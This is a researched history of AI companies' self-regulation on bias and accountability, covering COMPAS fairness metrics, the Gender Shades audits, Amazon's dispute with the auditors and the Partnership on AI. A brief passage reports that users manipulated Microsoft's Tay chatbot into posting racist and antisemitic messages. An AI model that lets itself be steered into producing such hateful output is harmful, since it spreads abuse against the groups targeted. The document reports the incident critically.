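# How AI developers came to recognise bias, trustworthiness and accountability as problems: a history of corporate self-regulation in AI ethics

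## What self-regulation, bias and accountability mean here

Corporate self-regulation in AI ethics means the rules that AI companies write for themselves and enforce themselves, if anyone does. Since about 2015, the large developers have published ethical principles, set up review boards and ethics teams, released tools for detecting bias, founded industry bodies and signed pledges to governments. Much of this responded to complaints from outsiders that AI systems made more errors about some groups of people than others, and that nobody in particular was accountable for those errors. Companies, governments and critics have since disagreed about whether voluntary commitments can replace binding rules, which are legal duties that a regulator or court can punish companies for breaching.

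### Forms of self-regulation

The term is older than the AI industry. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer protection by an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, applies it to groups of firms that agree to act by a common set of rules. In AI it also covers promises that one company makes alone. The forms differ mainly in how much of the work somebody other than the company does. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly like this:

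| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own principles | The company | The company | Whatever the company decides, plus bad press if outsiders notice |
| An industry body's code | The member firms | The body or the members themselves | Peer pressure, at most expulsion |
| A pledge to a government | Company and officials together | Usually the company, in its own reports | Embarrassment, and a better case for a law |
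| A standard checked by outsiders | A standards organisation, with industry taking part | An independent auditor or certifier | Loss of the certificate |
| Co-regulation | Lawmakers set the duty, industry helps write the detail | A public authority, partly through company paperwork | Legal penalties |

The step from a pledge to an outside check matters most in *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running. Its self-regulation scenario covers the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), individual companies' policies on scaling up their models, the 2023 White House pledges and voluntary use of a risk-management guide from NIST, the US standards agency. In all of these, the participants set the standards, and only reputation, contracts and pressure between firms enforce them. The study rates twenty governance mechanisms under four scenarios and finds self-regulation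 the weakest. Three mechanisms cannot work under it because each relies on an attestation that means little until a trusted third party verifies it. Self-regulation does better than the other scenarios only at keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

A pledge to a government is usually no more legally binding than a company's own principles, though it looks firmer because officials asked for it and announced it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 companies that made the 2023 commitments, and lists similar pledges under the G7, in Canada and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The White House commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which a later president could rescind. Because the commitments had no legal force, there was nothing to repeal.

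Co-regulation blurs the line between voluntary and binding rules. The European Union's AI Act is a law with public enforcement, yet *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that it relies unusually heavily on industry-led instruments and leaves providers wide discretion in interpreting their duties. This reliance also makes the law's timetable depend on the industry's, and late technical standards were a key reason the Act's obligations for high-risk systems were delayed. King, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, report that governments increasingly set objectives themselves and leave the means to private actors under public oversight.

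Other industries offer examples of self-regulation both working and failing. American toy makers wrote a safety standard in 1976, and the consumer safety regulator made it mandatory in 2012. American advertising bodies refer firms that ignore their recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, so their private rulings have the backing of a public agency. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the following year found that they were not fully complying. These examples come from the OECD, whose 23 formal case studies favour successes. They leave out fields where self-regulation was ineffective, and no independent evaluation exists for most of them.

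McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) reviewed about 100 sources for the British government in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*. Standards that industries define for themselves tended to be weak, notably in food and alcohol marketing. The threat of legislation, which scholars call the shadow of authority, could push firms to start a scheme or tighten one, although monitoring without an explicit threat may improve outcomes more. Lenient rules are also defensible because they attract more firms, and small improvements by many firms can be worth more than large improvements by a few. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and the reviewers found one study with an experimental design, so the review can suggest what to expect from AI companies but supports few firm conclusions about them.

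### Trustworthiness and accountability

Trustworthiness is a broad term for the properties that would justify relying on a system. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's risk-management guide, lists seven. A trustworthy system does its job accurately and consistently, does not endanger people or property, and withstands attacks and mishaps. Information about it is available and someone answers for it, and people can understand how and why it reached a result. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. These properties can conflict. When data are scarce, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects how fairly it treats people.

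Transparency and accountability are different, though NIST combines them in one item, "accountable and transparent", and company documents often don't distinguish between them. Transparency means making information available. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is merely supplying information.

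Suppose a company publishes test results showing that its product makes more mistakes about one group of customers. That is transparency. It becomes accountability if some body can demand the underlying data, question the people who ran the test, and do something about the answer. The US regulation of medical devices that use AI comes close to the full relationship. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates it strong on accountability because the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale, keeps a public database of adverse events, hears evidence in advisory committees and can order recalls. (These are one analyst's ratings, which Rost offers as hypotheses for others to test.)

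Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call the organisation to account. Bovens offers some support to defenders of voluntary schemes, because the consequences need not be fines. A ruined reputation also counts, and an organisation can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit. But it must feel obliged to account for itself to a specific forum, and not feel free to offer whatever account it likes. A company does not meet that condition just by listing accountability among its principles. Claiming the virtue without submitting to the mechanism is a large part of what critics call ethics washing.

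### Bias, and why the measure matters

Bias, in this literature, means systematic differences in how a system treats different groups or in how often it makes errors about them. (Since 2025 governments and companies have also used the word for political slant.) A system can be biased even if its programmers are not prejudiced. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, follows the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst in tracing unintended bias to five sources: the definition of what the system should predict, the labels on the training examples, how those examples were collected, the choice of features, and features that stand in for group membership. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applicants, using its own past admission decisions as the examples. The selectors had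 been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. The definition of what to predict can also cause bias. If an employer defines a good worker as one who is rarely late, its system will mark down people who can only afford to live far from work.

Finding out whether a finished system is biased requires a measure, and reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a classifier predicts who will default on a loan in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will default, and in group B, 200 will. In both groups, the classifier flags 80% of the people who will default, and 80% of the people it flags will default.

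| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 200 |
| Real cases found (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged (cases found ÷ 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not real cases | 500 | 800 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

The classifier treats the groups identically on two measures but not on a third, the false-positive rate. An innocent member of A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of B.

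Equalising the third measure, the false-positive rate, makes one of the others unequal. To bring A's rate down to 5%, the classifier can wrongly flag only 25 people in A. If 80% of its flags must still be correct, it can flag only 125 people in total, so it finds 100 of the 500 real cases instead of 400. If B's rate rises to 20% instead, the classifier makes 160 wrong flags and 160 right ones, so only half of its flags in B are correct.

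### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores and compared them with later arrests, counting any score of 5 or more as higher risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a higher-risk score, against 23.5% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants had been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the errors fell unfairly on black defendants.

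The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend. A re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its data set. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and affected the predictive values on which Northpointe's defence relied, but it hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates.

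So each side had a measure that favoured it, and two mathematical results showed why. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the measures together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate (the share of the group who are real cases), PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of real cases that the classifier misses. The equation follows from these definitions. The real cases found make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who are not real cases. For group A above, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative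 rates cannot both match.

In the Broward data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had been equally predictive for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, at the average rates in ProPublica's tables, the equation would still give false-positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. By this estimate, most of the gap that ProPublica found follows from the difference in recorded reoffending rates.

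Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores in general. They set three conditions. A score should correspond to the same real probability in each group; people who turn out to be real cases should have the same average score in each group; and so should people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem also covers risk scores assigned by people, so replacing the algorithm with a judge does not remove the conflict.

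Both proofs take the recorded base rates as given, and in Broward County those rates were based on arrests. Researchers cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, their records will over-represent the people who live there. Part of the difference between 51% and 39% could then reflect policing rather than conduct, though the proofs give no way to tell how much.

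It also cannot settle which measure to prefer. The argument for Northpointe's measure is that if a score of 7 means different things for black and white defendants, a judge has a reason to read it differently according to race. The argument for ProPublica's is that, among defendants who will not reoffend, none has done anything to deserve a higher score than the others. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to choose between the measures. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and shows that unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment where a high score brings a harsher penalty.

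Whoever picks the measure therefore largely decides whether a system passes. Some failures are too large for the choice of measure to hide, such as those the Gender Shades audit found in commercial face-analysis products in 2018. But in a case like COMPAS, an honest developer and an honest critic can analyse the same data and publish opposite verdicts. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and under self-regulation the person who decides normally works for the developer. No one had to defend the choice made for COMPAS. Rost notes that trade secrecy shielded the method and that there was no structured forum where Northpointe had to justify its errors. ProPublica could test the scores only because it filed a public records request, and it picked Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

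## How outside tests made developers admit bias, 2012–2019

ProPublica needed a public records request to test COMPAS, but consumer apps and cloud services were easier to examine because anyone could upload a photograph and look at the result. Between 2015 and 2019, outsiders tested products from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon this way. At first, developers treated the errors as bugs. By the end of the decade, Google and Microsoft were describing bias as a general risk of the technology they sold.

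Academics had described the problem long before. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) that software can discriminate systematically and unfairly because it absorbs existing prejudices, because of technical choices, or because people use it in settings its designers did not foresee. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research and four colleagues turned fairness into a mathematical constraint, under which a business picks the classifier that serves it best, provided that it treats similar people similarly. Online advertising was a leading example. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, tested real advertisements in 2013 by searching for more than 2,000 names. She found that names given mostly to Black babies brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often than names given mostly to white babies.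 Google, which delivered the advertisements, replied that it did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords.

This research had little visible effect on products. Developers could easily assume that a system trained on data had no prejudices of its own and that offensive output was an ordinary malfunction.

### Google Photos and Tay

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which automatically labelled the contents of users' pictures. In late June, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. He posted the result on Twitter, and Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, answered quickly. According to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), Zunger said that such errors could be caused by obscured faces or by the different contrast processing needed for different skin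 tones and lighting. He added that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. In a tweet preserved by the AI Incident Database, he put the error high on his list of "bugs you never want to see happen". A Google spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

Zunger took the complaint seriously, but he described the error as a technical fault that happened to produce a terrible word. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave a different explanation in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said the company had put too few photographs of Black people in the training data and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. If they are right, the error came from decisions about whose pictures to collect and who should test the feature.

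Google's first fix failed, so it stopped applying the label "gorilla" to anything. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app by searching a collection of 40,000 images. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. When The New York Times ran a test with 44 images in 2023, the app could not find baboons or orangutans either, so Google had apparently extended the block. Apple's photo app had much the same gap. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

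That is a reasonable position. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported removing the label, at least for a while. Few people need to search for gorillas, and with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will happen to somebody. But the block also removed the evidence outsiders needed to judge whether the promised improvements had worked. In 2023 Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk a mistake, though nobody outside the companies could test that guess in the apps.

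Blocking a few words also leaves all the other words in place. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer describes how Apple's app confused a late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with a family dog. (This is one user's experience and says nothing about how often it happens.)

Google learned something from the 2015 incident. Its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a former employee told The New York Times, and the company fixed the problem before customers had the product. Google also began to speak differently about bias in public. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that a Google director, in a later apology for another image-labelling service, called fairness one of the company's core principles. The same director went further than Zunger's tweets had, saying in AlgorithmWatch's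 *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that even an accurate model may learn or amplify biases already present in its data.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology on 25 March. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally re-released the bot during testing on 30 March, and it posted about drugs.

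Microsoft put much of the blame for Tay on malicious users, though it also conceded that it should have anticipated them. Neither Tay nor the Photos incident produced a measurement of how often the system failed, or for whom, because a few screenshots cannot show that. Both companies could close the matter by apologising and removing something.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She recalls this in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony for a congressional hearing (Buolamwini, 2019). She and Timnit Gebru went on to measure the problem. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so she was auditing her own employer, among others.

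Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a new test, because the existing ones could hardly detect bias. *Gender Shades* (2018) reports that a standard set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One face recognition system had scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin types in two other benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The first was a US government benchmark of 500 public figures chosen for geographical diversity, but only 4.4% of them, or about 22 people, were darker-skinned women. A classifier could misclassify all of these women and still score above 95%.

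Their replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for women's representation in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The photographs were public, and were easy cases because the lighting was steady and people faced the camera.

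Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, developed by dermatologists, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators labelled the photographs, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. The researchers then merged types I–III into "lighter" and IV–VI into "darker", so that a label off by one type would usually leave a face in the same group. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and lighter-skinned men, the largest group, 30.3%.

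In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Each classifier labelled faces male or female. The error rate below is the share of each group that a classifier mislabelled.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
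| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's classifier misclassified about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women, but only about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini told Congress that error rates reached 47% for women with some of the darkest skin types, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column shows how these failures could go unnoticed. A vendor could truthfully advertise 88–94% accuracy, even though darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark and 61–72% of the errors. Looking at gender and skin type separately would also have understated the problem, because Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

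Differences in picture quality might have affected the results, because the photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, and the European ones tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the picture quality matched Europe's and the members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. All three classifiers again did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 23.8% to 36.0%, and Microsoft's classifier made errors only on them. This is fairly convincing evidence that picture quality doesn't explain the gap, although the South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the near-zero error rates for them are rough. It does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which none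 of the vendors described.

None of the three vendors documented how its classifier performed on existing gender benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed their results much as security researchers disclose a software vulnerability, by warning the manufacturer privately and publishing after a fixed period. They sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the results, names included, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference on 24 February. By then IBM had a new version, 66 days after the private notice, and she presented IBM's updated results alongside her own. Microsoft and Face++ followed with new versions in late June, one day apart.

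IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and both stressed better training data. Megvii engaged less than either, at least in English. On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, tested all three products again on the same benchmark. They also tested Amazon's Rekognition, which police forces were using, and a product from Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The first audit had not covered either company.

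| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 | 51% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 | 93% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 | 88% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | | |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | | |

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) gives the improvement as "17.7% - 30.4%", meaning percentage points, as the table's subtraction shows. IBM's improvement of 17.7 points halved its error rate, and Microsoft's 19.3 points removed nearly all of its error. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not improve by doing worse on other people.

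IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the auditors' 17.0%. The figures differ because IBM counted only answers to which its system gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted whichever label scored higher. As in the COMPAS dispute, the developer and the auditor each chose a defensible way to count. But IBM's method left out faces that its product could not classify confidently, and in 2017 its confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women. The auditors' method left out faces that a product failed to detect at all, which was the failure that had led Buolamwini to use a white mask.

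### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon was the only one of the five companies to attack the research in public. It had already responded to an earlier test of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used the service at its default confidence setting of 80% to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence (Wood, 2018). In January 2019 he also wrote AWS's reply to Buolamwini and Raji, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, in which he called their paper misleading.

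Wood's main objection was that they had tested the wrong feature. One Rekognition feature describes a face (smiling, bearded, male) and another matches a face against a collection, and police searches use the matching feature. He was right that a gender classification error rate is not a misidentification rate, and readers who took 31% for the chance of a wrongful match misunderstood the study. Buolamwini replied that developers should check any system that analyses faces for bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. In Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, 26 researchers argued that bias in one feature is a reason to worry about the other. NIST supported their argument in 2019, when it examined 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for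 Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. But those results cannot settle whether Rekognition's matching feature was biased, because Amazon had said that nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside its own cloud.

Wood also complained that the auditors had not stated a confidence threshold. IBM's two figures, 3.46% and 17.0%, show how much a threshold can matter. But the objection was weaker in practice, because one of the two police forces known to use the product was not following the 99% threshold recommended in Amazon's documentation. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later explained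 that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon responded with its own tests of a version of Rekognition released in November 2018, after the audit. It ran this version on more than 12,000 images, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification between the groups. It also searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million others and got no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. Both results are good if accurate, and the first would mean that Amazon had closed a very large gap in a few months. But Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity, and an average for African Americans can hide a high error rate for those with the darkest skin. For the search test, Wood's post gives only the false matches, but a buyer also needs to know how many matches were missed, because a stricter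 threshold increases that number. Buolamwini objected that nobody outside Amazon knew enough about its test images to assess the result. She also pointed out that customers sometimes use older versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one.

The 26 researchers included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, partly because no law or standard ensured that police would use it without infringing civil liberties. Metz and Singer note in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft also signed. Amazon said it would support national legislation, and it kept selling to the police until the halts of 2020.

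### How much public naming explains

Buolamwini and Raji conclude that Gender Shades moved the companies it named to act. The table above compares those three companies with two it did not name, but nobody tested those two, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. The auditors also chose Amazon because of its police customers and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades. Both companies had heard about the problem before the second test. Kairos's chief executive had published a response to the first study, and Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). But nobody had published either company's error rate for this task. The comparison suggests that companies do more about a bias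 once it is published than when they only know about it, but five companies are too few to show this.

The updates themselves are better evidence. Two of the three companies cited the audit, all three acted within about six months of the private notice, and accuracy improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. The last point is weaker evidence, because error rates for lighter-skinned men had almost no room to fall. The approaching publication date may also have done more than publicity to prompt the updates. IBM released its new version two weeks after the first press coverage. That is very little time to retrain and release a commercial product, so IBM had probably started when it received the private notice. By then it knew that the paper would be published and that it also covered competitors.

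The speed also shows that the errors were not especially hard to fix. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5% within about a year of the first test, despite any difficulty cameras have with dark skin. The most likely reason it had not done so earlier is that nobody had made it a priority. Defenders of self-regulation can take some comfort from this, since no law required any of these changes.

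The improved scores are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, however, because a vendor could have tuned its product to the benchmark's faces without improving it much for others. The auditors had not given the benchmark to any company, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it. The companies also did not disclose their new training data. Gathering more varied faces can also do harm. IBM built a large, diverse collection from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. The New York Times reports that contractors collecting dark-skinned faces for Google in 2019 targeted homeless people. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), who include Buolamwini, warn that well-intentioned audits can hurt the people they are supposed to protect.

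Accountability in Bovens's sense requires somebody who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Buolamwini and Gebru could publish their findings, but the companies could answer as they liked. IBM used a different counting method, Amazon disputed the study, and Megvii barely replied. *Gender Shades* uses the word more narrowly, to mean reporting results by subgroup and working to close the gaps, and leaves consent and redress aside. IBM and Microsoft became more accountable by that definition in 2018, but little changed by Bovens's except that their reputations were at stake, and only for as long as somebody kept testing.

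A benchmark also does not measure what happens when customers use the product. Buolamwini told Congress in May 2019 that American police forces did not report how their face recognition systems performed and were not required to. In Britain, South Wales police did report, and 91% of their system's matches were wrong. She asked for a moratorium on police use until regulation was in place, and argued that even an accurate system lends itself to abuse. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written in December 2018 that some uses of facial recognition raised the risk of decisions that were biased and, in some cases, broke discrimination law. Microsoft also asked for regulation, but Smith said that a ban on all government use would go too far.

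Outsiders can no longer obtain the original benchmark to repeat the test. European data protection law now covers many of the photographs, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it would stop providing them. It offers the classifiers' original outputs from the 2018 study instead.

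## Industry bodies, ethics boards and published principles, 2014–2019

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI research company, for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology. By the end of 2019 the large developers had also founded an industry body, the Partnership on AI, and several had published ethical principles. Most of the developers' ethics boards stayed secret or collapsed. The Partnership and the principles lasted longer, and the principles sometimes changed what a company sold, but neither let outsiders force a company to do anything.

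### DeepMind's ethics board

The public learned of DeepMind's ethics board from a leak to the news site The Information. The Guardian asked about it several times over the next three years and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the board had convened, that its discussions were confidential, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. DeepMind would not name the members.

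DeepMind's founders seem to have cared about the board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not taken part in the negotiations, told The Guardian that as far as he knew Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised oversight. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was signed in the year before the acquisition. Under it, an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, that DeepMind ever built.

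On paper the board had a great deal of power, but nobody outside could tell whether it was independent or had ever used that power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence in 2017, arguing that because the board dealt with long-term questions, doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. That was a fair point three years after the sale, but a weaker one by 2021. In April of that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended talks in which DeepMind's managers had sought more independence, perhaps through a legal structure like those non-profits use. DeepMind's founders had wanted a check on Google, but according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

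DeepMind ran a second board much more openly. From June 2016 a panel reviewed its health projects, including its work with British public hospitals. The company published the members' names, among them Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet. They were unpaid and could criticise the company in public, but they served at its invitation, which it could withdraw. The harshest judgement on the hospital work came from Britain's data protection regulator, which found in July 2017 that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed another Wall Street Journal report that Google was closing the panel.

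### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, a non-profit that would develop best practices and give the companies a place to discuss ethical problems. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its first co-chairs. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) promised "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Apple joined in January 2017.

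Members sign up to eight principles, which the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out on a single page. They promise to spread the benefits of AI widely, to listen to the public, to do open research on ethics, and to keep AI systems understandable to people. They also accept that AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", and they oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The words "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" do not appear, although Google Photos and COMPAS had both made headlines by then. (The Partnership set up a working group on fairness in 2018.)

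Members promise only to "endeavor to uphold" the tenets. If a member sold a police force a system that arguably violated human rights, the tenets would provide no way to file a complaint, no inspection, no deadline for an answer, no penalty, and nobody to decide whether the sale broke the promise. The Partnership was a place for discussion and could not hold a member to account in Bovens's sense.

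The Partnership on AI's governance was more balanced than its origins suggest. Six board members from non-profits joined in 2017, matching the six companies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies provided the initial funding through multi-year grants, after which corporate members paid dues and foundations gave grants. In 2025, companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy the rest, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The budget is small for a body meant to steer some of the world's richest companies. Its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), shows revenue of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million, after a deficit of about $1.5 million the year before.

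The Partnership on AI grew from its founding companies to more than 80 member organisations by 2019. Universities, charities, news organisations and United Nations agencies joined, and by 2020 non-profit and civic groups made up over half the members. In 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries, according to its *Annual report 24* (2025).

The Partnership mostly produced guidance, and other organisations used some of it. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline of its first decade, lists the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures launched in 2020. It also lists a project on documenting machine-learning systems, which a White House document later cited. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on hiring people to label training data. The Partnership also takes some credit for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity,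 which develops ways to mark where an image or video came from, because members discussed the idea at its 2019 meeting. These are the organisation's own claims. In most of them a company adopted a recommendation that suited it, which is useful but doesn't show what happens when a recommendation would cost a member money.

A 2023 framework on AI-generated media came closest to imposing an obligation. Organisations that supported it reported how they had applied it, and 18 eventually submitted case studies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Joining was still voluntary, and the companies that joined reported on their own conduct.

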